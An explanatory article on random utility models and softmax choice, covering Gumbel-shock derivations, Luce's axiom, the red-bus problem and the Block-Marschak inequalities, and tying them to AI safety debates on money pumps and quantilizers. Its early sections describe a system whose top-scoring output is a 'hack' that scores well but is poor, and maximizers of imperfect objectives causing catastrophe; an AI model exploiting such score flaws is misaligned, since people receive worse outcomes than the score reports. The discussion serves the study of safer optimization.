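# Random utility models and softmax choice: does adding random shocks make a randomized policy a utility maximizer?

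## What is softmax choice, and why ask whether it maximizes anything?

Softmax choice is a rule for choosing at random that gives every available option some chance and better options a higher chance. Economists call the rule logit and use it to predict how commuters split between cars, buses and trains. In machine learning, it turns a language model's internal scores into the next word. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) lists three separate origins for the formula: an axiom about choice from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1959), the economist Daniel McFadden's work on consumer demand (1974), and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

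McFadden's derivation is unusual because it starts with an agent that never picks at random. The agent always takes the option with the highest utility at that moment, yet the derivation still arrives at the softmax probabilities. The same behavior can therefore be described as a lottery or as maximization. Which description fits matters to AI safety researchers, because some of them fear maximizers and some propose randomizing as a solution.

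### The rule, with numbers

A *menu* is the finite set of options an agent can choose from on one occasion. Each option *i* has a *utility* $u_i$, a number that is higher the better the option is by the agent's own standard. Softmax choice picks option *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the menu and *T*, the *temperature*, is a positive number that sets how random the choice is.

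Take a menu of three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and set the temperature to 1. The three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The agent takes the best option about two times in three and the worst about one time in eleven. Other temperatures give other mixtures of the same three options:

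| Temperature | *a* (utility 2) | *b* (utility 1) | *c* (utility 0) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 1.981 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.851 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.575 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.320 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 1.067 |

Near zero the agent almost always takes *a*, and at very high temperatures it might as well roll a three-sided die. (Helzner works with the inverse, 1/*T*, and calls it sensitivity, so that a higher number means a closer tracking of utility.)

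The choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility relative to the temperature. The odds of *a* against *b* are $\exp((2-1)/T)$, so adding 100 to every utility leaves them unchanged. Multiplying every utility and the temperature by ten also leaves them unchanged, so a temperature of 1 has no meaning until the scale of the utilities is fixed.

In a language model, the menu is the whole vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model's raw scores, called *logits*, take the place of the utilities in the formula. Buchanan and Foster (2026) build on this match in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The sampling temperature that a user sets applies to the model's choice of tokens. Helzner distinguishes it from the temperature that best describes the model's decisions, such as which insurance claim to investigate first.

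The last column of the table uses *expected utility*. When an option can lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. A coin flip between an outcome worth 4 and an outcome worth 0 has expected utility 2, so an expected-utility maximizer would find it exactly as good as *a*. The same calculation applies when the agent itself chooses at random. At temperature 1 the softmax agent averages 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 = 1.575, while an agent that always chose *a* would get 2.

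No temperature closes that gap entirely, and neither does any other lottery over the menu. Appel's *infrafunctions and robust optimization* explains that a mixture of options can be the best move only if each option in it is itself a best move. A utility maximizer may therefore flip a coin to break a tie, but it has no reason to give *c* a 9% chance.

### The charge of domination

The classic case for maximizing expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. An agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they obey four axioms: the agent can compare any two prospects (completeness); if it finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C (transitivity); mixing the same third prospect equally into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it (independence); and no prospect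 is infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). The theorem doesn't cover what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom, which is what money-pump arguments try to show.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, since it pays a lot more. To that, the candidate prefers an associate professorship at $5,500, which is more prestigious for only a little less money. And to that, for the same reason, the candidate prefers the full professorship. A dean who knows all this sells the three swaps in order, for $20 each. After three trades the candidate holds the original contract and has lost $60, and the dean can start again. (Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the story for an AI safety audience in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*,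 with slices of pizza and a loss of one penny.)

Gustafsson points out that the simple version fails if the candidate sees all three offers coming, because the candidate will take the first swap and refuse the second, knowing where it leads. But the dean can reorder the offers. Suppose the first offer is to pay a fee now, keep the full professorship and end the matter. Refusing brings an offer of the associate post, and refusing that brings an offer of the assistant post. The candidate reasons backward. At the last step, they would choose the assistant post over the full professorship, and at the second step they would choose the associate post over the assistant post. The choice now is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus a fee. The candidate prefers the latter, so even with full foresight they pay at once to keep a professorship they could have kept without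 paying.

Paying for what one could have kept for free is a *dominated* action, meaning that some other available action is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument about AI is that capable systems will not keep choosing dominated actions, so they will behave like expected-utility maximizers. This matters in practice, Buchanan and Foster argue, because people now let language models negotiate and advise on investments for them. If a model's choices run in a cycle, the other party to a deal can exploit this to drain money from the person the model acts for.

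That short argument is weaker than it looks, because money-pump arguments are not theorems and some of their premises are contested. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Critics focus on completeness, because an agent that cannot rank two prospects may still avoid every money pump by following a simple policy, such as never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

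The softmax agent has no cycle of preferences, since it favors *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *a* over *c*. But compared draw by draw with an agent that always takes *a*, it does equally well in 66.5% of draws, worse in the other 33.5%, and never better. It therefore appears to be dominated, even without anyone trying to exploit it.

### Why anyone would want the randomness

Some safety researchers want an agent of roughly this kind anyway, because the utilities inside an AI system are a score that people wrote down or trained, and that score leaves things out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. Left alone, a system produces each of two outputs 49% of the time and a third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the system's scores for them are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score ranks the two common outputs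 correctly, but the rare third output is a hack that happens to score well. Left alone, the system averages 0.743 in true acceptability. If it always picks the output with the top score, it always produces the third and gets 0.4.

Picking the option with the highest score is, in effect, a search for the option whose score is most overestimated. The essay *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* gives this as the reason to randomize, and concedes that a randomizing agent is less useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable maximizer of an imperfect objective leads to catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behavior is safe, and an agent whose capability is limited by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The theorem concerns limits on capability in general, so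 it supports randomizing only indirectly.

Some flaws in a score are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true value plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so choosing the top-scoring option is still right. Errors matter when they change which option a maximizer picks.

The best-known design for randomizing on purpose is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts with a fraction *q* and a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability, and draws an action at random in proportion to the probability it kept. It imitates the base distribution when *q* = 1 and becomes a maximizer as *q* shrinks toward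 zero. On the menu of *a*, *b* and *c*, with an even base distribution and *q* = 0.5, it chooses *a* two times in three, *b* one time in three, and *c* never.

Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced the paper with the example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most a hundred times. This is because cutting the distribution down to a fraction *q* and scaling it back up makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so no expected harm can grow by more than that factor.

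The rule, applied to the three outputs above with *q* = 0.5, keeps all of the hack's 2% and 48 points of the first output's 49%. After rescaling, the hack comes up 4% of the time and the good first output 96%, so the average acceptability is 0.88, higher than for either the untouched system or the maximizer. This result depends on *q*. At *q* = 0.02, the top slice contains only the hack.

A softmax agent offers no such protection because its formula has no base distribution, so it does not account for the hack's rarity, the only warning sign available. On the same three scores at a temperature of 0.1, it produces the hack 49% of the time and averages about 0.62. MIRI notes that the quantilizer also has weaknesses. It depends entirely on the choice of base distribution, its guarantee weakens when the agent acts many times, and the guarantee is worth little if ordinary actions already tend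 to be very good or very bad.

### The puzzle

There is a case for AI systems that do not always take the top-scoring option, but there is also an argument that any such system does worse than it could by its own standard. McFadden's result seems to offer a way out. Suppose the softmax agent's utilities get random shocks, drawn from the right distribution, before each choice, and the agent then takes the option with the highest total. It will pick *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as before. When it takes *c*, the shocks have raised *c* above the other two, and if the shocks are part of what the agent wants, *c* was the best option at that moment. On that reading, the comparison with the agent that always takes *a* used the wrong utilities, and the softmax agent did not choose a dominated option.

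That conclusion may come too easily. If we can justify any choice by adding whatever number makes it come out on top, every agent is a maximizer and the label rules nothing out. Gustafsson runs into the same difficulty with money pumps, where any sequence of choices is compatible with rationality if people can describe outcomes as finely as they like. The economists' model is not quite that permissive. It forbids the distribution of the shocks to vary with the menu, so it rules out some behavior. How much it rules out determines whether we learn anything by calling an agent a maximizer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians for definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to measure in an AI system and to detect when a system has none. A definition of maximizing that fits every possible policy could never be used to show that a system has no goals.

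## How does maximizing utility plus random shocks give exactly the softmax formula?

The fixed utilities in the earlier example, 2 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 0 for *c*, are called *systematic utilities*. An option's *realized utility* is its systematic utility plus its *shock*, a random number drawn anew before each choice. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest realized utility follows a *random utility model*, provided that the distribution of the shocks does not change with the menu. How often the agent chooses *a* depends on that distribution, and most distributions give no simple formula for it, but one gives the softmax formula.

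### The derivation

The distribution carries the name of the statistician Emil Gumbel. In its standard form, the probability that a shock comes out below *x* is

$$F(x) = \exp(-\exp(-x))$$

It looks like a bell curve with the right side pulled out. A shock below −2 turns up about once in 1,600 draws, a shock above 2 about once in eight. The average is 0.577 and the standard deviation 1.28. (The name varies in the older literature, where psychologists wrote "double exponential" and some economists wrote "Weibull".) The derivation also needs the density, which is the slope of *F*:

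$$f(x) = \exp(-x)\,\exp(-\exp(-x))$$

Mukoyama (2019), in *Discrete Choice with Random Utility*, writes the proof out line by line. Its core is short. Every option draws its own shock, independently of the others. Suppose that *a*'s shock has come out at *x*, so that *a* has a realized utility of $u_a + x$. Option *b* falls short of this if its own shock is below $u_a + x - u_b$, which happens with probability

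$$F(u_a + x - u_b) = \exp\left(-e^{u_b-u_a}\,e^{-x}\right)$$

In the example, $e^{u_b-u_a}$ is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, and $e^{u_c-u_a}$ is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. If *x* is 0, *b* falls short with probability 0.69 and *c* with probability 0.87. The shocks are independent, so both fall short with probability 0.69 × 0.87, or about 0.60.

For a general *x*, the product of the two probabilities is $\exp(-(0.368+0.135)\,e^{-x})$, since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. It remains to average over all the values that *a*'s shock might take, each weighted by its density. The density brings in one more factor of $\exp(-e^{-x})$, so the number in the exponent becomes 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503:

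$$P(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\left(-1.503\,e^{-x}\right)dx$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into the area under $\exp(-1.503\,t)$ from zero to infinity. This area is 1/1.503, or 0.665, which is the softmax probability of *a*.

Nothing in this depended on the particular utilities. For any option *i* on any finite menu the number in the exponent is $\sum_j \exp(u_j-u_i)$, with *i* itself contributing the 1, and so

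$$P(i) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp(u_j-u_i)} = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

The derivation works because the double exponential turns a product over all the rivals into a sum. Normally distributed shocks don't allow this step, and with three or more options they leave an integral with no closed form. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, judged the general version, where shocks can be correlated, impractical for standard statistical work on more than four options.

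### Drawing the shocks on a computer

To simulate the model, a computer can generate random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and turn each number *U* into a Gumbel shock with the formula $-\log(-\log U)$, the inverse of *F*. The decimals of π, taken three at a time, can replace the random numbers so that anyone can repeat the run. The shocks to *a*, *b* and *c* then come from 0.141, 0.592 and 0.653 in the first draw, from 0.589, 0.793 and 0.238 in the second, and so on.

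| Draw | Realized utility of *a* | Realized utility of *b* | Realized utility of *c* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 0.67 = 1.33 | 1 + 0.65 = 1.65 | 0 + 0.85 = 0.85 | *b* |
| 2 | 2 + 0.64 = 2.64 | 1 + 1.46 = 2.46 | 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 | *a* |
| 3 | 2 + 0.26 = 2.26 | 1 + 0.82 = 1.82 | 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | *a* |
| 4 | 2 − 0.24 = 1.76 | 1 + 0.37 = 1.37 | 0 + 2.09 = 2.09 | *c* |
| 5 | 2 − 0.49 = 1.51 | 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 | 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 | *a* |

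The next five draws give *a*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *a*. In total, the ten draws give six choices of *a*, two of *b* and two of *c*, while softmax predicts 6.7, 2.4 and 0.9 on average. The counts are roughly in line with the predictions, but ten draws are too few to confirm the formula.

Programmers use this procedure to sample from softmax and call it the *Gumbel-max trick*. The program adds a Gumbel shock to each score and returns the option with the largest total. Ordinary sampling computes the softmax probabilities first, which requires a sum over the whole menu, but the trick doesn't need that sum. The program can go through the options one at a time, keeping only the best so far, or split a long list between several machines and compare their winners. If the scores are a language model's logits, the selected option is the next token.

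Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, sets out another proof, by Holman and Marley, that replaces the shocks with waiting times. Each option has an alarm that rings at random moments, at an average rate of $\exp(u_i)$ times an hour: 7.389 for *a*, 2.718 for *b* and 1 for *c*. The agent takes the option whose alarm rings first. Together the alarms average 11.107 rings an hour, of which 7.389 are *a*'s, so *a*'s alarm rings first with probability 7.389/11.107, or 0.665. Minus the logarithm of each waiting time is the option's realized utility in the random utility model, so the option whose alarm rings first is the one with the highest realized utility.

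A program that uses the trick maximizes utility plus random shocks on every run, so its choice is fully determined once the shocks are fixed. A program that uses the ordinary method never computes realized utilities. Both produce the same choice probabilities, so an observer couldn't tell which one was running from any number of samples.

### Temperature is the size of the shocks

So far the temperature has been 1. Multiplying every shock by a positive number *T* changes the temperature to *T*. The agent then chooses the option with the largest $u_i + T\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a standard Gumbel shock. Dividing every total by *T* does not change which one is largest, so the agent would make the same choice by comparing $u_i/T + \varepsilon_i$. This is the original problem with $u_i/T$ in place of $u_i$, so the choice probabilities are softmax at temperature *T*.

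So the temperature *T* is the scale of the shocks, and their standard deviation is 1.28 times *T*. At a temperature of 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.32, so *a*'s lead of 1 over *b* is about three standard deviations, and the shocks seldom reverse it. At a temperature of 10, the standard deviation is nearly 13, and leads of 1 or 2 hardly affect the choice. Mukoyama proves that as the scale goes to zero, the probability of choosing the best option goes to one, with options that tie for best getting equal shares, and that as the scale goes to infinity, all options become equally likely.

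This also explains why multiplying both the utilities and the temperature by ten doesn't change behavior. Choices depend only on how large the shocks are relative to the differences in utility, so an agent with weak preferences and small shocks looks the same as one with strong preferences and large shocks.

### The value of the best option

How high is the winning total, on average? The highest realized utility is below some number *m* exactly when every option's realized utility is below *m*. Multiplying those probabilities gives

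$$\prod_i \exp\left(-e^{u_i}e^{-m}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-(m-L)}\right), \qquad L = \log\sum_i \exp(u_i)$$

This is again a Gumbel distribution, shifted to the right by *L*. Its average is therefore *L* + 0.577. The 0.577 comes only from the fact that standard Gumbel shocks don't average zero. Subtracting 0.577 from every shock changes no choice, since all options lose the same amount, and it leaves an average of exactly *L*. At a temperature *T* the general formula is

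$$V = T\log\sum_i \exp(u_i/T)$$

This is the *log-sum value*, the expected realized utility of the best option when shocks average zero. For *a*, *b* and *c* at temperature 1, it is log 11.107, or 2.41. The ten draws from π average 2.36 after the same correction, which is closer than ten draws would usually come.

The value exceeds 2, the systematic utility of the best option, even though the shocks average zero. This is because the agent chooses after the shocks arrive, so it tends to pick options with favorable shocks. The average systematic utility of the chosen option is 1.575, as before. The remaining 0.83 is the average shock of that option.

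Mukoyama's proof also shows that the realized utility of the chosen option is the same on average whichever option the agent chooses. Here that average is 2.41, so the shock to the chosen option averages 0.41 when the agent takes *a* and 2.41 when it takes *c*. Measured by realized utility, the agent therefore does as well on average in the 9% of cases where it takes *c*, the "worst" option, as in the rest. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether the shocks are part of what the agent wants.

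The slope of the log-sum value with respect to an option's utility is that option's choice probability. *The role of entropy in the logit model* (Galichon, 2026) explains this with a population of consumers, each with a different set of shocks. If the systematic utility of *a* rises by 0.01, the 66.5% who were already choosing *a* gain 0.01 each. Some others switch to *a*, but they were almost indifferent before and gain almost nothing. The average therefore rises by about 0.00665, which is the probability of *a* times the increase. This result, the Daly-Zachary-Williams theorem, also holds for other distributions of shocks, as long as ties almost never occur.

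Galichon also shows that the 0.83 is the *Shannon entropy* of the choice probabilities, which measures how spread out they are and equals minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. Of all lotteries over the menu, softmax has the highest sum of average systematic utility and entropy. It scores 1.575 + 0.83, or about 2.41, while always taking *a* scores 2 + 0 and choosing evenly among the three options scores 1 + 1.10, or 2.10. Softmax can therefore also be described as the choice of an agent that has no shocks and picks a lottery, valuing spread for its own sake. In the first description, the agent picks an option after seeing its shocks. At other temperatures, the entropy in the sum is multiplied by *T*.

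### From Thurstone to McFadden

The idea of random shocks came from psychological research on how people judge which of two tones is louder. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed that each stimulus produces a fluctuating impression and that the subject reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. He tentatively gave the fluctuations a normal distribution, and in a passage that Yellott quotes, he suggested that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried". The Gumbel distribution was not an obvious candidate because it became prominent in statistics only a year later, through work on the largest of many random numbers.

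In 1959, Luce started instead from a condition on observable choice probabilities, without modeling the mental process behind them. Luce noticed that for choices between two options, this condition gave almost the same predictions as Thurstone's normal shocks, and asked whether another distribution would give exactly the same predictions for menus of any size. Holman and Marley found that Gumbel shocks do. Luce and Patrick Suppes published their result in a 1965 handbook chapter.

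In 1960 the mathematician H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak brought both ideas into economics. They proved that some random utility model can produce every set of choice probabilities of Luce's kind. According to McFadden, they showed that suitable shocks exist but did not construct them.

McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* was a working paper in November 1972 and appeared as a book chapter in 1974. In an essay for Access Magazine, McFadden recalls drawing on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to find a practical way to put the ideas into empirical models. According to the Nobel Prize's *Daniel L. McFadden* page, the method helped to predict how many people would use public transport. McFadden received the economics prize in 2000.

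In Thurstone's psychological model, the shocks occur within one person, who may judge the same two tones differently tomorrow. An economist can read the same equations as describing a population of people with different but fixed tastes, where the randomness comes from which person the researcher happens to observe. McFadden points out that the two readings are formally equivalent, and recommends the second as consistent with ordinary economic rationality because each person's tastes stay the same. Only Thurstone's reading applies to a single softmax agent that faces the same menu repeatedly.

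### Luce's axiom

Luce's condition, the *choice axiom*, requires that when some options are removed from a menu, the agent's choice probabilities for the remaining options are the original ones, rescaled to add up to 1. If *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, then the agent must choose *a* from a menu of just *a* and *b* with probability 0.665/0.910, or about 0.731.

When every option has some chance of being chosen, this is equivalent to *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. The odds of *a* against *b* are 2.72 to 1 on both menus.

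Softmax satisfies the axiom because the denominators cancel in the ratio of two softmax probabilities, leaving $\exp(u_i-u_j)$. Conversely, any agent that obeys the axiom follows a softmax rule. Let $v_i$ be the agent's probability of choosing *i* from the menu of all options. By the axiom, its probability of choosing *i* from a smaller menu is $v_i$ divided by the sum of the *v*'s on that menu. Setting $u_i = \log v_i$ gives $v_i = \exp(u_i)$, so the rule is softmax at temperature 1. The weights are unique up to a common factor, so the utilities are unique up to an additive constant.

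So Luce's axiom and softmax are equivalent, with utilities equal to the logarithms of the weights. Any set of positive probabilities on a single menu is softmax, with the logarithms of the probabilities as utilities, so the axiom rules out behavior only across several overlapping menus. For example, if an agent chooses *a* over *b* at odds of 3 to 1, and *b* over *c* at odds of 2 to 1, the axiom implies that it chooses *a* over *c* at odds of 6 to 1, or with probability 0.857, which an experimenter can check.

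It is hard to tell softmax from a model with normal shocks using only choices between pairs of options. In the same example, normal shocks fitted to the first two probabilities predict 0.865 for the third, while softmax predicts 0.857, and it would take thousands of trials to distinguish the two.

### Why the shocks have to be Gumbel

Gumbel shocks are sufficient for softmax. Yellott asked whether they are necessary. The answer depends on the size of the menus.

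With two options, only the difference between the two shocks matters. To get softmax, that difference must follow the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Two Gumbel shocks produce this difference, but so do two shocks from a mirrored Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the left. Other distributions also work, including one that takes at least a page to write down. Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it, but choices between pairs alone cannot rule it out.

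Back-to-front shocks give the same choice probabilities as softmax for every pair of options, but not for all three together. When only *a* and *b* are offered, *a* still beats *b* 73.1% of the time. When *c* is offered too, the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.702, 0.245 and 0.053, whereas softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding *c* therefore raises the odds of *a* against *b* from 2.72 to 2.87, which violates Luce's axiom.

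Yellott's theorem generalizes this. If the shocks are independent draws from one distribution, and Luce's axiom holds on all menus of two and three options whatever the systematic utilities, then the distribution is Gumbel, up to a shift and a change of scale. The proof uses the fact that choices among three options determine the joint distribution of two differences (*b*'s shock minus *a*'s, and *c*'s minus *a*'s). Because both differences include *a*'s shock, their joint distribution is enough to recover the distribution of a single shock if its Fourier transform is never zero, as is true of the Gumbel. Yellott conjectured that this recovery works for other distributions without the Fourier condition, but later published a note with a counterexample, which does not affect the theorem about Gumbel shocks.

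The conclusion that the shocks must be Gumbel depends on their being independent. If the agent's mood adds the same random amount to every option's utility, its choices don't change. The shocks are now correlated and need not be Gumbel, yet the agent still follows softmax. Yellott observes that without independence, the shocks' distribution can't be recovered from choices.

If the agent picks its *worst* option, the one with the lowest realized utility, its choices generally don't follow softmax with the utilities reversed. Finding the lowest total is the same as flipping the sign of every utility and shock and finding the highest, but the flipped shocks no longer have a Gumbel distribution, because that distribution is not symmetric. Option *c* therefore comes out worst 70.2% of the time, rather than the 66.5% that softmax with reversed utilities would give. This also explains Luce's 1959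 result that no model of this type can obey the axiom for both best and worst choices unless all the options are equally likely.

Yellott uses a choice of drinks to explain why the shocks must follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If they are instead offered ten identical servings of each, the probability of choosing coffee ought to stay the same. In a random utility model with independent shocks, each serving has its own shock, so only the largest of the ten shocks for each drink matters. The largest of ten Gumbel shocks has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by log 10. This shift is the same for every drink, so it doesn't affect the choice. Yellott proves that no other distribution keeps the probabilities the same. For example, if the shocks have an upper limit, then with enough servings every drink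 has a shock close to that limit, and the person almost always takes the drink with the highest systematic utility.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Ten copies of *everything* cause no trouble. Copies of one option do, and this is the best-known failure of softmax.

Half the commuters in a town drive and half take the blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus on the same route at the same times. Nobody cares about the color, so we should expect half to still drive and a quarter to take each bus. Softmax cannot give this answer. It keeps the odds of car against blue bus at 1 to 1, and the odds of red bus against blue bus are also 1 to 1, so it predicts that a third of commuters choose each option. This means one driver in three switches to a bus. With ten colors of bus, only one commuter in eleven would still drive.

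McFadden credits the objection to Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, and illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles. (Many teachers use the buses, including Rodríguez in *The Conditional Logit Model*.) McFadden also shows that a different shape of shock wouldn't help. If any two of the three options tie when offered as a pair, a model that depends only on average utilities must give each of the three a probability of one third. Independent normal shocks fail in the same way.

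The mistake is to assume that the two buses receive separate shocks. Anything that makes a commuter dislike the blue bus this morning, such as rain at the stop, applies to the red one as well. If both buses share a single shock, the better of the two is never better than the blue bus was alone, so the commuter still chooses the car half the time and the buses split the other half. This model is no longer softmax, but it is still a random utility model, because the agent still takes the option with the highest total and the distribution of the shocks still does not depend on the menu.

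Varied tastes have much the same effect. Suppose every commuter follows softmax at temperature 1, but half of them value a bus at 5 more than the car and the other half at 5 less. Adding a second bus lowers the share of drivers only from 50% to 49.5%, because very few people were undecided between car and bus. The town as a whole therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though each commuter satisfies it.

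Economists now use mixtures of this kind more than plain softmax in studies of consumer demand, under the name *random coefficients logit*. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) derives these mixtures from requirements on choice probabilities, much as Luce did for softmax. It shows that only mixtures of softmax rules, with utilities that are weighted sums of the outcomes, meet three requirements. The first is that outcomes that are better in every respect are chosen at least as often, and the second is that small changes in outcomes produce small changes in probabilities. The third and main requirement is that adding an unrelated decision to the model doesn't change its predictions for the original one. For example, if a ride-hailing driver picks one trip in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the earnings, time and fuel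 simply add up, the model should predict the same morning choice whether or not it includes the afternoon. This requirement doesn't restrict how probabilities change when a near-duplicate option is added, such as a bus painted a different color.

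## Which kinds of random behavior can a random utility model represent?

If the shocks can have any distribution and any correlation, as when the two buses share a shock, the model can represent far more behavior than it can with independent Gumbel shocks. It may even be able to represent every randomized policy as a utility maximizer.

On a single menu, every policy does pass, because the logarithms of its choice probabilities can serve as softmax utilities. An agent that picks *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 gets the utilities −4.61, −2.41 and −0.11. By the same recipe, a roulette wheel is a maximizer with equal utilities for all its numbers. (An option with probability zero has no logarithm, but shocks with an upper limit can keep it from ever winning.)

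If the distribution of shocks may change from one menu to the next, the model can fit any choice probabilities, however many menus we observe. Suppose an agent always picks *a* over *b*, but always picks *b* once *c* is also on offer. A modeler could fit one distribution to the small menu and a different one to the large menu. A random utility model rules out some behavior only because its definition requires the same distribution for every menu.

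### A lottery over rankings

Suppose the agent draws a shock for every option that it might ever face, including those missing from today's menu. The realized utilities then put all the options in order, and the agent takes whichever available option stands highest. The size of the gaps makes no difference. A random utility model therefore amounts to a lottery over rankings, as Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, shows. (Ties have to have probability zero, or the choice probabilities on a menu of two would add up to more than 1.)

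Three options have six possible rankings. For the softmax agent with utilities 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, the lottery looks like this:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Choice from *a*, *b* | Choice from *a*, *c* | Choice from *b*, *c* | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 0.486 | *a* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| *acb* | 0.179 | *a* | *a* | *c* | *a* |
| *bac* | 0.216 | *b* | *a* | *b* | *b* |
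| *bca* | 0.029 | *b* | *c* | *b* | *b* |
| *cab* | 0.066 | *a* | *c* | *c* | *c* |
| *cba* | 0.024 | *b* | *c* | *c* | *c* |

The probabilities of the rows where the agent takes *a* from the menu of *a* and *b* add up to 0.731, as before. Other lotteries over the same six rows give other random utility models, most of which are not softmax. An agent's behavior fits a random utility model if a single lottery over the rows reproduces its choice probabilities on every menu.

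### Regularity and the Block-Marschak inequalities

Whenever *a* is the best of all three options, it is also the better of *a* and *b*, so the agent can't choose *a* more often from the full menu than from the menu of two. This is an instance of *regularity*, the condition that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Regularity is much weaker than Luce's axiom, which requires the odds between existing options to stay exactly the same. It is the first condition to check for any randomized rule, including quantilizers. People violate regularity when a menu gains a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, because they then choose that better option more often.

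Write $P_{ab}(a)$ for the probability of choosing *a* from the menu of *a* and *b*, and $P_{abc}(a)$ for the probability of choosing it from all three. Regularity then requires

$$P_{ab}(a) - P_{abc}(a) \ge 0$$

The difference is the probability that *a* beats *b* but is not the best of the three, which happens only under the ranking *cab*. For the softmax agent it is 0.731 − 0.665 = 0.066, as in the table. There are six such inequalities, one for each ranking.

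A similar calculation gives the probability that *a* is the worst of the three. Start with 1, subtract the occasions on which *a* beats *b* and those on which *a* beats *c*, and add back the occasions on which it beats both, because the subtraction has counted them twice:

$$1 - P_{ab}(a) - P_{ac}(a) + P_{abc}(a) \ge 0$$

For the softmax agent this is 1 − 0.731 − 0.881 + 0.665 = 0.053, the sum of the rows *bca* and *cba*. The same inequality must hold for *b* and *c*. With the trivial requirement that the three probabilities on the full menu are not negative, there are twelve *Block-Marschak inequalities* in total.

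For larger sets of options, the pattern of subtracting and adding back continues. For a menu *D* and an option *x* on it, the inequality is

$$\sum_{E \supseteq D} (-1)^{|E \setminus D|}\, P_E(x) \ge 0$$

where the sum runs over *D* and every larger menu that contains it. The sign is plus if the larger menu has an even number of extra options and minus if it has an odd number. Saito, following Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik, proves that the sum is the probability that *x* is the best option in *D* while every option outside *D* ranks above *x*. A negative sum would therefore be a negative probability, and no lottery over rankings can produce one.

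Block and Marschak had shown by 1960 that every random utility model satisfies these inequalities. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if the choice probabilities are known for every menu and satisfy all the inequalities, then some random utility model produces exactly those probabilities. Barberà and Pattanaik independently proved the same theorem in 1986.

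With three options, the proof takes a few lines. Give each ranking the probability that its regularity inequality assigns to it. None of the six is negative, and they add up to 1, because each of the three pairs contributes 1 and the probabilities on the full menu come off twice. The rankings with *a* on top then have a combined probability of

$$[P_{bc}(b) - P_{abc}(b)] + [P_{bc}(c) - P_{abc}(c)] = 1 - P_{abc}(b) - P_{abc}(c) = P_{abc}(a)$$

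as they should, and the menus of two work out in the same way.

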